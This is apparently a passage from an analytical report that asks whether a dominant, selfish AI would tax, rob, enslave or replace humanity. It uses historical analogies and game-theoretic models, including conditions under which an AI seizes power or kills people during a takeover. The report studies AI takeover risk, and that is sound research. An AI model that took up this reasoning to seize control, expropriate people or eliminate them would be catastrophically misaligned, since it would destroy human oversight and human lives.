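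When coltan prices rose, armed groups also dismantled the tax offices and courts they had been running in nearby villages, because they now had an easier source of income. A dominant AI that got most of its income from mines or solar power would similarly have little reason to provide services to people.

Villagers did not always benefit from having a stationary bandit. Sánchez de la Sierra measured their welfare by their cattle purchases and the number of weddings and people moving in. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia and 0.32 higher under members of the army than with no stationary bandit. It was not reliably higher under groups that served foreign interests, even though they also taxed and offered protection. Sánchez de la Sierra attributes the difference to militias and soldiers caring more about the villagers. If so, a purely selfish AI would be more like the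 groups that served foreign interests.

The explanation does not fit all the evidence. Regional militias account for most of the militia result, and villagers considered them legitimate in only 20% of cases, about the same as the 17% for foreign groups. The villages' own militias had much closer ties to the people but produced no significant gain, perhaps because they were too weak to protect anyone.

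A higher price makes a place more worth keeping but also more worth fighting over, so these results do not isolate the effect of a ruler's time horizon. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that comes closer to isolating it. In 2009 the Congolese army drove the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group, out of villages it had been taxing in the Basile chiefdom. The army was too weak to protect the villages afterward, and the rebels survived in the forested hills nearby. The rebels could still reach the same people but could no longer expect to tax them.

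The rebels turned to pillage. In each targeted village, the yearly chance of kidnapping rose by 24 percentage points, of plunder by 10 and of rape by 18, and attacks stayed high for four to five years. No other rebels in the region changed their behavior this way. The rebels avoided villages where soldiers were staying and used informants to find out who had anything worth stealing, which suggests that revenge was not their main motive. One villager explained that when armed men will not control a village for long, there is "nothing for them to save". State officers now collected taxes informally, and the yearly total fell from $17,902 to $10,620 per village, but the villagers were much less safe.

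This is strong evidence that restraint can depend on expecting to stay, because the rebels had not become greedier and the villages had not become less productive. An AI close to dominance that expected people or a rival AI to displace it would be in a similar position, and might take as much as it could first.

### Beaver and the Hudson's Bay Company

The Hudson's Bay Company, a British fur-trading business, treated beaver differently depending on who else could trap them. Its merger with the North West Company in 1821 removed its main competitor across most of what is now Canada. George Simpson, who governed much of its territory, then set yearly beaver quotas for many districts and discouraged summer trapping, though some managers exceeded their quotas. A University of Washington account of the historian Schefke's research also describes several attempts to help dwindling stocks recover.

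In the Snake River basin, south and east of the Columbia River, the Company did the opposite. Britain and the United States had agreed in 1818 that citizens of both countries could use the region, and the Company expected the Americans to eventually get this part of it. In an 1824 journal entry quoted in Oregon Encyclopedia's *Hudson's Bay Company*, Simpson called the area a rich preserve of beaver that "for political reasons we should endeavor to destroy as fast as possible".

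Ott, in *"Ruining" the Rivers in the Snake Country*, describes how the Company carried this out. It sent large trapping parties through the basin year after year and paid many of the trappers for each pelt beyond what they owed for supplies, which gave them a strong incentive to take as many as they could. The Company's expeditions there took roughly 35,000 beaver, about 18,000 of them on six expeditions led by Peter Skene Ogden, and beaver nearly disappeared from the region.

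The Company had little to gain from sparing beaver that Americans could trap the next year, on land that it expected to lose. It also wanted to turn the basin into a "fur desert" that would discourage American trappers from crossing to its richer grounds in present-day British Columbia. Its directors had considered holding the Columbia region at a small loss to protect the north. Destroying the beaver was therefore worth more to the Company than the price of the pelts.

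Ball (1985), in *The Monopoly System of Wildlife Management*, points out that in the richer northern grounds, individual Carrier families owned the beaver streams and limited their own catch. Trespassers risked death. Simpson himself observed in 1828 that the beaver would have been wiped out if everyone had been free to hunt them. Because beaver stay in one place, secure control of a single stream was enough to conserve them, so the northern grounds do not show that a large monopoly was necessary.

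The Company's record supports the idea that sole control encourages restraint, although its destruction of beaver is better documented than the results of its conservation. The record also suggests that the period before an AI becomes dominant could be especially dangerous. An AI competing with others might destroy factories or even populations to keep its rivals from using them, when it would have preserved them as a secure ruler.

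### Thompson's model of a selfish AI

Thompson applies Olson's reasoning to a superintelligent AI that does not value human welfare. In the paper's running example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson starts with a world where people can punish the AI, then removes their protections one at a time.

The AI gains more by stealing zinc than by buying it, but being caught and punished is worse for it than either. People will punish theft if doing so would hurt them less than letting the AI keep the zinc. If the AI knows this, it buys the zinc. If punishing the AI would hurt them more than the theft, the threat of sanctions isn't credible and the AI steals. Thompson notes that people might sensibly tolerate some thefts, as they tolerate some crime.

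**Competition.** In this case, no human government can punish the AI, but equally powerful AIs control neighboring areas. If one AI takes everything, people can move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI would rather take a moderate amount each year than drive them away. This protects people only if they can leave and each AI's territory is secure. Rivalry between the British and American trappers didn't protect the beaver, because both sides were competing for the same animals.

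**Taxation.** In the version that fits a dominant AI, people have nowhere to go. Each period, the AI can steal everything or tax. Stealing brings in $S$ the first time but only $s$ in every later period, because people have lost the means or the motive to produce much. Taxing brings in $T$ every period, where $S > T > s$. The AI can also buy zinc, but this is always worse for it than taxing.

With a discount factor of $\delta$, taxing forever is worth $T/(1-\delta)$ today. Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

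$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $T \ge S - \delta(S-s)$, and therefore

$$\delta \ge \frac{S-T}{S-s}$$

If $S = 10$, $T = 4$ and $s = 1$, the AI taxes when $\delta \ge 6/9 = 2/3$.

| $\delta$ | Value of taxing | Value of stealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 |
| 2/3 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 19 |

The condition is easier to interpret as a return on investment. An AI that taxes gives up $S-T$ now and gains $T-s$ in every later period. In the example it gives up 6 to gain 3 a period, a return of 50%, so taxing is better if the AI's discount rate is below 50% per period. If $S$ were 100 because the AI could also seize land and buildings, the return would be 3/96, or about 3%, and $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.97.

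Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But an AI that can double its wealth every year has a $\delta$ of 0.5, and in the example it would steal. Thompson also warns that designing AI systems to care only about the near future, as some safety researchers have proposed, could lead a powerful one to steal. Events in Basile after the rebels lost their future income support that warning.

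Thompson suggests that the AI might even limit its own power, for instance by fixing a tax schedule or capping its share, so that people would produce more. People would have to believe the limits would last, and Olson's point about absolute rulers applies here, because an AI that nobody can stop could change the schedule at any time.

**Credit.** In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take zinc from people and no interest in what happens to them later. Thompson borrows the idea from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI takes the zinc if people produce a lot of it, so they produce only what they need, and the AI must pay in advance if it wants more. It does so if $\beta \ge I/E$, where $\beta$ is its discount factor for the delay, $E$ is what the traded zinc is worth to it and $I$ is what it could earn by leaving people alone. If $E$ is 5 and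 $I$ is 3, $\beta$ must be at least 0.6.

People might take the advance and produce nothing. Thompson argues that they would not, because the AI would then seize what little they had. But breaking the promise would also spare them the work of producing the zinc, and the model leaves out that benefit.

Thompson says people are worse off in the credit version than under a taxing AI, but the paper's payoffs imply the opposite. Trading on credit gives people their best possible outcome, and even being ignored is better for them than being taxed. They do well in the credit version because they can refuse to produce, a choice Thompson does not give them in the taxation version. In reality, a dominant AI could in either case threaten people who stopped working.

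Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But the first two are certain under a dominant AI, so the argument depends entirely on $\delta$ and the three payoffs.

The payoffs depend on human output staying valuable. Thompson argues that it would, even if the AI could make zinc better than people can, because the AI's computing power might be more useful for harder problems. But in the model, the AI can't replace people with something more productive. If it could remove them and still earn at least $T$ a year from their land, $s$ would be at least $T$, and the AI wouldn't choose taxation however patient it was.

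The payoffs also depend on people producing less when the AI takes more from them. If the AI could force them to keep working after it had taken everything, $s$ would rise and the AI would have less reason to hold back.

### Whether a dominant AI would act as one owner

In Thompson's taxation model, too, a single owner collects all the future income that restraint preserves. The paper implicitly assumes that the AI can control any other AIs that work for it. If it could not, those AIs might each take from the same people, like the nine bandits in the village.

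This can happen in a formally united organization. The Congolese army, for example, absorbed former armed groups, whose members often kept their old chains of command and collected illegal taxes for themselves.

An AI may not be safe from its own copies, even if they all have the same goal, as Salib (2024) explains in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Suppose an AI's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips that it makes, and it builds a more capable AI with an exact copy of that goal. The new AI wants to maximize the number that *it* makes, so the two compete for steel, and the new one is likely to win. Copies of an AI would have the same problem if each wanted resources for itself. To avoid it, they would all have to want to maximize the same total, such as the number of paperclips they make together, and the original would still have to make sure that the new AI did not develop dangerous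 goals of its own.

Salib concludes that an AI capable of improving itself may choose not to, for the same reasons that people fear AI. Its choice depends on which abilities it acquires first. An AI that can improve itself before it can recognize the danger may do so and lose control to its successor. If it recognizes the danger but cannot make the successor share its goals, it should wait. If it can also make the successor share its goals, it can become more powerful and still act as one owner. Salib predicted that progress would pause at roughly human-level AI if the decision were up to AI systems. No such pause has happened, although people still decide whether to build the next model.

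In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), Joshua Gans makes a related argument that a paperclip-making AI might not try to seize all resources, because it would have to delegate the job to AIs it could not control. People would benefit because these subordinates threaten the AI, whether or not it needs anything from people. But Salib points out that Gans relies on two strong assumptions: that the AI can improve itself only by creating narrower AIs that specialize in gaining power, and that it cannot make them share its goals. If either is false, the subordinates may be much less of a threat.

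Even copies with competing goals may cooperate more easily than people do. Salib cites game theory research suggesting that AI systems can overcome some of the problems that keep people from acting together.

If the copies did split, it would matter how they divided the people they ruled. Copies with secure territories could each have an encompassing interest in their own subjects, and people might be able to move between territories. Copies that shared subjects would tend to take too much from them. Copies fighting over territory might do what the Company did in the Snake River basin.

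### How little a ruler need leave its subjects

Even a united and patient ruler may leave its subjects very little. How much it takes depends on how strongly people respond to losing what they make. Suppose that output falls by $\varepsilon$ percent when the share people keep falls by 1%. The share that brings the ruler the most income is then

$$t^* = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

In the village example $\varepsilon$ is 1, so the ruler takes half. The villagers keep 25 units, a quarter of what they would have had if nobody took anything. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the ruler takes 91%, output falls from 100 units to 79, and the villagers keep about 7.

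Congolese miners could protect some of their income by hiding gold. An AI that could watch everyone all the time would leave few hiding places, and if it could also detect and punish idleness, $\varepsilon$ might fall close to zero. The AI would then need to leave people only enough to stay alive and fit for work.

Thompson accepts that an AI with an encompassing interest might enslave people. It would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised the total value it could extract from them over time, and it would have no reason for cruelty that reduced output. This reasoning doesn't rule out profitable cruelty, such as that on shrimp farms and Caribbean plantations.

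A ruler interested only in income would also have no direct reason to support people too old or ill to work. It might still support them if workers would otherwise produce less, for example because they worried about their parents or their own old age.

Children are a long-term investment for the ruler. Suppose a child costs the ruler 1 unit a year for 18 years and then works for 45. At a discount rate of 5%, raising the child pays only if the adult yields at least 1.6 units a year beyond upkeep. At 20%, the adult must yield nearly 26 units. Caribbean planters often found it cheaper to buy newly enslaved Africans than to let the people they already held raise families.

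## Replacing the weaker party with something more productive

A dominant AI might replace people with machines, whereas Caribbean planters replaced enslaved workers with other enslaved workers. Replacement here means removing the weaker party and giving its land, energy or materials to something that yields more. Thompson's model of a taxing AI doesn't include this option. Even people who work hard and bring in a steady income can be replaced if machines would bring in more from the same land.

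The usual answer to this worry is comparative advantage. In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Some people conclude that a superintelligent AI would always do better by trading with humans.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

The essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* imagines a person and an AI that both make hamburgers and cat videos. The table shows how many joules each needs to make them.

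| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI | 5 | 20 |

The AI is far better at making both hamburgers and videos. But making a video takes the AI as much energy as making four hamburgers, while it takes the person only as much as making one. Suppose the person makes a video and trades it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20, so both do better than they would alone.

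The AI would do better still by taking the 10,000 joules the person would use to make a video, which is enough for the AI to make 500. A trade saves it only 10 joules. Repeating the trade doesn't make up the difference, because the person uses another 10,000 joules on every video, which the AI could have taken instead.

Ricardo compared trade with no trade. According to *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, this comparison makes sense only if each side can refuse to trade and keep what it has. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal exchange cloth and wine. In the essay's version, a dictator of England conquers Portugal instead. He would still have each country make what it was relatively best at, since that produces the most. But he would decide whether the Portuguese gained anything, and their alternative to working for him would be death rather than self-sufficiency.

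The person in the hamburger example also has to own the energy. The AI would never trade more than 20 joules for a video, because it can make one with that much. Someone who had to buy energy from the AI would use 10,000 joules to earn at most 20. That person would starve, even though comparative advantage still determines who should make what.

Powerful countries usually trade with weaker ones rather than conquer them, even when they could. One reason, according to the hamburger essay, is that hardly any country is better than another at everything, let alone by a wide margin. Much of a country's value also lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would damage and could not quickly rebuild. An AI that could build better factories and workers from the same materials would lose much less by destroying the existing ones.

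### Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that superintelligent AIs would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so large. Earth intercepts about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. For Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with a fortune of $170 billion, the same fraction would be $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect him to do it.

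People might offer to pay a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77, which would work only if Arnault wanted the cookie, valued it at more than $77, and couldn't get one for less. A superintelligence could instead use the sunlight to make whatever people offered, and it would be odd if people could use that sunlight to make more of what the AI values than the AI could.

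The argument also depends on the AI wanting nearly all the energy it can get. Yudkowsky thinks an AI with modest aims would be less profitable, so companies would then build a more ambitious one. Even a lazy AI might build a hardworking one to serve it. And if training gave an AI a hundred different goals, more energy would probably help with at least one of them. An ambitious AI is more likely to become dominant, though none of this proves that every AI would be ambitious.

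One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that billionaires routinely pay workers far more than $77, and adds that AIs will start out within an existing system of law and property. Even a completely selfish AI might then obey the law, as a selfish person does, because other people would stop trading with it if it cheated them. This is a good reason to obey the law, but it doesn't apply to an AI that no one can punish and that doesn't need anyone's trust.

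Another complaint in the comments is that the essay never shows that taking would leave the AI better off than trading. That is true, but Yudkowsky claims only that the size of the solar system gives an indifferent AI no reason to spare Earth. Whether taking is better for the AI depends on how much it would lose in a conflict and how much people could offer it over time.

### Many small trades against one seizure

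In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein try to show that trade can be worth more than attack. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. In their model, a side that attacks while the other is cooperating gains 5,000 units, and the game ends. Each round of trade gives both sides 3 units, so after 1,667 rounds trade has brought each side more than an attack would have.

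They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. That is true only for a very patient AI. With a discount factor of $\delta$ per round, trading forever is worth

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

which is more than 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. If a round lasts a week, the AI's discount rate must be below about 3% a year. At a higher rate, no number of rounds would be enough.

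Salib and Goldstein designed the model for AIs of roughly human ability, which would risk losing a war with humans. They accept that a much more powerful AI might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. They point out that even if human labor became worthless, an AI might still prefer to buy people's land and computers rather than fight for them, because a war would destroy some of that property. But that reason would last only until people had sold what they owned.

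### Working horses after the tractor

Horses show how owners treated a useful workforce once a cheaper substitute appeared. Ricardo's theory does not apply to them, because they never agreed to trade with their owners and could not leave.

Machines did not threaten horses at first. As railroads spread across the United States in the nineteenth century, the number of horses rose, because people needed them to haul goods to and from the stations. The decline began when engines could do the hauling and plowing too. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives the numbers:

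| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million |
| 1958 | 3.3 million |

The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026), an agricultural news service.

A 1943 study in the South found that for some jobs, using a tractor instead of mules cut operating costs per acre by up to half. Tractors also freed land, since horses and mules had been eating the crops from about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland.

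Horses and mules lasted longest where replacing them was expensive relative to the work they did. By 1958, two southern regions had more than 38% of them, up from 17% in 1920. Many farmers there grew a few acres of cotton or tobacco and could not afford a tractor. But this protection was already disappearing as farmers combined small farms into larger ones. In 1956, about two-thirds of the American farms that still used horses or mules for field work did so fewer than ten days a year.

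Owners did not have to kill all these animals to get rid of them. In 1940 federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000 for animal food, equal to 6% of that year's fall in numbers. By 1956 the figure was 185,000, or 49% of the fall. Much of the earlier decline probably happened because owners stopped breeding replacements as their animals died. An AI with no natural lifespan could likewise replace humans without violence by making it hard for them to have children.

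Horses did not disappear altogether. *"Pasture" Prime?* (2025), an analysis by the American agricultural lender Farmer Mac, calls the horse industry alive and well and says horses are now kept for both practical use and pleasure. They have survived partly because their owners enjoy them, and an AI might not enjoy having people around.

People can learn new jobs far more easily than horses can, which makes them harder to replace and helped them when earlier machines took over particular kinds of work. But this adaptability would protect them from a dominant AI only while they could do some job worth more to the AI than the best other use of the resources they consume.

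### Land and labor in colonial history

Colonial governments also chose between using people and removing them. Patrick Wolfe's *Land, Labor, and Difference* compares how colonizers exploited land and labor in the cases of African Americans, Native Americans, Afro-Brazilians and Australian Aborigines. His later paper *The Settler Complex* (2013) says that in the United States, slaveholders preserved enslaved Black people "carefully—albeit not kindly" because their labor was valuable, while settlers tried to eliminate Native Americans to get their land.

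Population figures fit this contrast. The census counted about 1.2 million enslaved people in 1810 and nearly 4 million in 1860, although the United States had banned the import of captives in 1808. The Native American population fell from perhaps 600,000 in 1800 to about 237,000 in 1900. Disease caused part of this decline, so not all of it reflects settlers' intentions.

Indian removal and the expansion of slavery worked together in the American South. In the 1830s the US government forced some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws off their land there. Slaveholders then moved hundreds of thousands of enslaved people onto it to grow cotton. Settlers needed labor to profit from the land, but not from the people who already lived on it.

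Native people were able to do the work that colonizers brought in others to do. Wolfe notes that colonizers in Fiji dismissed Fijians as unfit for labor and brought in South Asians, while planters in Queensland shipped Fijians to Australia and found that they worked well. Workers far from home had less chance of escape and no claim to the land. The founder of New Orleans suggested trading local Native people for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean, since neither group could easily run away in a new place. Being useful therefore gave people little protection if the stronger party could get the same labor from others who were easier to control.

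A people could be removed without being killed. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, distinguishes elimination from genocide. Australian officials, for example, took Aboriginal children from their families to absorb them into white society.

Colonists often took land and also used the labor of the people who lived there. Spanish colonists used Native labor in the mines of the Andes, and Australian cattle ranchers relied on Aboriginal workers. *Settler Colonialism as a Structure?* (Zwiers 2025) describes a Dutch officer on Java who bought a plantation, called the surrounding land an empty wilderness, and put local people to work there. A dominant AI might also take most of the land and keep some of the people.

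### Colonists who traded with Native nations

Colonists also traded extensively with Native peoples, which seems to contradict the view that a stronger party takes what it wants. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2021), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, describe trading networks that stretched across North America before Europeans arrived. Colonists adopted some of the goods Native traders used as money. The early United States recognized Native nations as sovereign owners of their land and made treaties with them to acquire it.

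Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, asked why settlers negotiated in some periods and fought in others. According to The American Conservative's summary, their answer was that the choice depended on whether fighting or negotiating was less burdensome. Violence becomes more likely when fighting gets easier, for instance because one side has better weapons, and bargaining becomes more likely when it is clear who owns the land. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Settlers had usually needed to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias, but from the 1840s a standing federal army could fight for them.

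The army may not be the whole explanation, because a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics puts the end of the more peaceful period at about 1830. Counting treaties makes the earlier period look more peaceful than it was, because Carlos and colleagues place the treaties on a spectrum from free exchange to outright theft. They also found that Native nations lost land faster where more settlers had moved into neighboring counties. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871.

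Trade between settlers and Native nations benefited both sides for a long time, but it lasted while Native nations could fight back and settlers were few. Much of the trade was settlers buying land, which left Native nations with less to sell, as Salib and Goldstein would expect. A dominant AI would start with the advantage that settlers took two centuries to gain.

Settlers competed with one another for land, so one who held back might just lose a farm to someone else. A dominant AI would not face that pressure against restraint. In 1763 the British government forbade settlement west of the Appalachians, partly to protect the fur trade and avoid another expensive war, but it could not make settlers obey. A single ruler in full control might have kept the trade going longer, but would still have had to compare the income from furs with what farms on the same land would yield.

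### Taxing, stealing or replacing

Thompson's choice between taxing and stealing can be extended to include replacing the weaker party. The extension is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are made up.

Taxing still brings in 4 units every period, and stealing brings in 10 at first and 1 in each later period. The AI can now also replace people with machines. This costs 50 immediately, after subtracting whatever the AI seizes in the process, and yields 10 a period from the next period on. With a discount factor of $\delta$, the three plans are worth:

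$$\text{Tax: } \frac{4}{1-\delta} \qquad \text{Steal: } 10+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \qquad \text{Replace: } -50+\frac{10\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

| $\delta$ | Tax | Steal | Replace | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 | −40 | Steal |
| 0.8 | 20 | 14 | −10 | Tax |
| 0.9 | 40 | 19 | 40 | Tax or replace |
| 0.95 | 80 | 29 | 140 | Replace |

Patience makes an AI more restrained only up to a point. Stealing is best when $\delta$ is below 2/3, taxing is best between 2/3 and 0.9, and replacing is best above 0.9. An impatient AI steals because it does not care much about the income it will lose. A moderately patient one taxes people, which leaves them able to produce. A very patient one replaces them because it accepts a large loss now for a higher income later.

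The AI taxes people when its discount rate is between about 11% and 50% per period. If a period is a year, an AI whose wealth initially doubled every year would steal from people, switch to taxing them as its growth slowed, and start replacing whoever was left once its returns fell below 11%. Slower growth would make an AI a better manager of a fishery, but it could also make the AI more dangerous to people whose land had a more productive use.

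Let $C$ be the cost of replacement, $Y$ what the machines yield per period and $T$ the tax. Taxing is at least as good as replacing when

$$\delta \le \frac{C+T}{C+Y}$$

If the cost of replacing people rises from 50 to 200, the upper limit on $\delta$ rises from 0.9 to 0.97. More valuable human output widens the range at both ends. If the AI could collect 7 a period in tax instead of 4, with the other payoffs unchanged, taxing would be best for any $\delta$ between 1/3 and 0.95. If it could collect 10 or more, replacing people would never be worthwhile.

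But if replacement costs less than 8 in the original example, taxing is not the best option at any value of $\delta$. As of late 2026, replacing people would be extremely expensive because robots still cannot maintain the machines that AI runs on. That cost is likely to fall as robots improve.

If the cost of replacing people is falling, the AI also has a reason to wait. At a $\delta$ of 0.95, it would replace them immediately if the cost were going to stay at 50, but if it expected the cost to drop below about 47 by the next period, it would do better to tax them for one more period first. While it waited, it would treat people just as a permanently restrained ruler would, like Stock's imaginary AI that looks after people for a century.

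### The cost of sparing humans

How much an AI would give up by sparing humans depends on when it makes the choice. People now farm nearly half of the world's habitable land and use about 20 trillion watts of power. When an AI first became dominant, humans would be using many of the most convenient resources on the planet. If it later collected all the Sun's energy, those 20 trillion watts would be about one part in 19 trillion of its supply.

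Keeping people alive would take even less power. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky puts the total for 8 billion people at 800 billion watts. Leaving Earth its sunlight would take far more, because the planet receives about 170,000 trillion watts, more than 8,000 times humanity's total power use. One commenter notes that the AI would also have to keep the waste heat from its solar collectors away from Earth, or the planet would overheat despite the gap.

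An agent that gains nothing from humans loses something by sparing them, even if the loss is small. It chooses whichever option leaves it with more, so being rich doesn't give it a reason to accept that loss. Commenters have pointed out that Arnault does give to charity, about $100 million in all by one estimate. But he gives to causes he cares about, so his giving is an example of altruism rather than self-interest.

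A better reply is that killing people would also take resources. One commenter argues that the United States could easily conquer Costa Rica but does not, because it would lose more than it gained. An AI would likewise leave humans alone if removing them took more resources than it freed up. This is possible, but sunlight provides a great deal of energy over time. Even if removing humans took as much energy as humanity now uses in a year, Earth receives about that much from the sun in an hour.

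An AI might not need Earth's sunlight until it had used the easier sources of energy, and that delay could save people for a while. But the AI would start on Earth, where sunlight is close at hand. Another commenter adds that extra energy early on could let an AI send out more probes sooner, and so reach distant stars before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

Once an AI had the Sun's whole output, even a slight reason to want humans around could justify leaving Earth its light, because the benefit would only need to be worth a billionth of that output. But the AI might get the same benefit with less energy by keeping only a few humans, much as governments keep samples of the smallpox virus in freezers.

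## Reasons for restraint that do not rest on dependence

An AI that no longer needed people could still have selfish reasons to spare them. Fighting them might do the AI more harm than good, or they might be useful later. Someone stronger might be watching. The AI might also want a reputation for keeping its promises.

### The cost of conflict

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so both would have done better to agree at the start on the division that the war eventually produced. They fight anyway, and political scientists call this the inefficiency puzzle of war. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that even very intelligent agents may not always compromise, because the best strategy available to an agent that is unsure about its opponent can still end in a war that both regret.

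Even when the two sides do compromise, the weaker one may get very little. In the standard bargaining model, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, two sides dispute something worth 1. The stronger side would win a war with probability $p$, at a cost to itself of $c$. It will accept any deal that gives it at least $p - c$, so the most the weaker side can get is

$$1 - p + c$$

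If two sides are evenly matched and one would lose the equivalent of a tenth of what is in dispute by fighting, the other can get up to 60% of it. If an AI were certain to win and would lose the equivalent of a thousandth by fighting, humans could get at most a thousandth. If the dispute were over all the world's land, that would be about the area of Bangladesh.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), analyzes the same choice from the AI's side. He compares the AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative to doing so. Besides the chance of success, the choice depends on how satisfied the AI is with the alternative, how much it wants what it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, and how bad failure would be. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment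 system and would have a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million. She might refuse because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong, or is afraid of prison.

Let $N$ be the value of the peaceful plan, $L$ the value of a failed attempt, and $W$ the value of success, after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes about getting there. Seizing power is the better plan when

$$p > \frac{N-L}{W-L}$$

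If success is worth 100, failure 0 and peace 90, the AI gains from attacking only if its chance of winning is above 90%. An AI that was already doing well and had a lot to lose might therefore stay peaceful for a long time. But when it is almost certain to win, the AI attacks if success is worth even slightly more than peace. Carlsmith adds that an AI with many easy ways to take over can choose the one it minds least, so its inhibitions matter less too. He thinks much of the classic case for expecting AIs to seize power relies on victory being this easy.

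People who expect compromise usually reply that victory will not be easy. An AI could get rich by selling its work, without risking a war in which other AIs might side against it. This is a good reason for restraint if the AI is one of many. Carlsmith also doubts that the first superintelligent AI would automatically be able to take over, because somewhat weaker AIs would already be helping to guard against it. But this reply depends on the AI not being dominant, so it doesn't show that a dominant one would compromise.

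More power does remove one motive for killing people, the danger they pose. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because they would find it harder to win or keep power without doing so. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that even a superintelligent AI would have this motive, since people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them would be easier than watching them all. A commenter replies that several AI guards for every human would use few resources compared with keeping the humans alive. If so, a secure AI could safely leave people alone, though it would also lose little by killing them.

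An AI's incentive to avoid conflict therefore protects people best before the AI becomes dominant. At that stage, they can hold out for decent treatment as part of a deal. Afterward, the effort involved gives the AI a reason not to kill them, but only if they have nothing worth that effort to take.

### Keeping humans in case they prove useful

An AI that spares people can still kill them later, but it cannot undo their extinction. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023), an open letter to a future AI by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller, opens with this argument. An AI that plans to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, and it might discover that humans are useful or that it had misunderstood its own goals. The letter draws heavily on the researcher Alexey Turchin, whose *Message to Any Future AI* addresses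 a young AI that is smarter than people but still improving itself.

The argument needs humans to have some chance of proving useful. It also needs the AI to be unable to get the same benefit cheaply once they are gone. Suppose that humans turn out to have a use worth $V$ with probability $q$, and that the AI could recreate them from records at a cost of $M$. Keeping them alive until the AI finds out is worthwhile only if it costs less than

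$$q \times \min(V, M)$$

If $q$ is 1%, $V$ is a million and recreating humans is impossible, the AI should be willing to spend up to 10,000 on keeping them. If it could recreate them for 100, it should spend no more than 1. So good records are a substitute for living people. The letter comes close to conceding this when it asks an AI determined to kill everyone to first make sure it can bring them back.

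Records of humans might be enough for most of an AI's purposes. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suggests that an AI interested in its own history might preserve human brains "in amber" or store the arrangement of their atoms in a file. One reply is that living people can answer new questions that records can't, because records contain only what somebody thought to measure. The letter offers to keep producing training data and asks for a few centuries in which people could look for ways to be useful.

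That reply justifies keeping some people, but not billions. Everyone carries two copies of most genes, so the chance that a random sample of $n$ people includes a genetic variant with frequency $f$ is

$$1-(1-f)^{2n}$$

A sample of 5,000 people would have about a 99.995% chance of including a variant found in one in a thousand gene copies. Covering languages and cultures would take more people, but even 100 speakers of each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would come to only 700,000 people, about one in 12,000 of those now alive.

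An AI that wanted people for their different ways of thinking might need even fewer of them. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the same supplement, argues that such an AI could design other AI minds that used less energy than humans and differed from one another far more than humans do. In chess, a human working with an AI beats a human alone but loses to an AI alone.

The AI's uncertainty would also shrink. One commenter on the letter, writing as an AI that cares only about making squiggles, promises to keep people around for now but warns them, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long". Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10% chance that humans have some hidden use, and that if they do, each year of research has a 20% chance of revealing it. After ten years of finding nothing, the AI would put the chance that the use exists at 1.2%, and after 30 years at about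 one in 7,000. An AI that could think much faster than people might do the same research in far less time.

Unlike the prospect of losses from conflict, this reason for restraint does not weaken as an AI grows more powerful, because it depends on what the AI knows rather than on who can resist it. But it favors whichever way of keeping the option open uses the fewest resources. Greenblatt ranks digital copies of people as needing fewer resources than keeping their bodies alive in shelters, and shelters as needing fewer than preserving the Earth.

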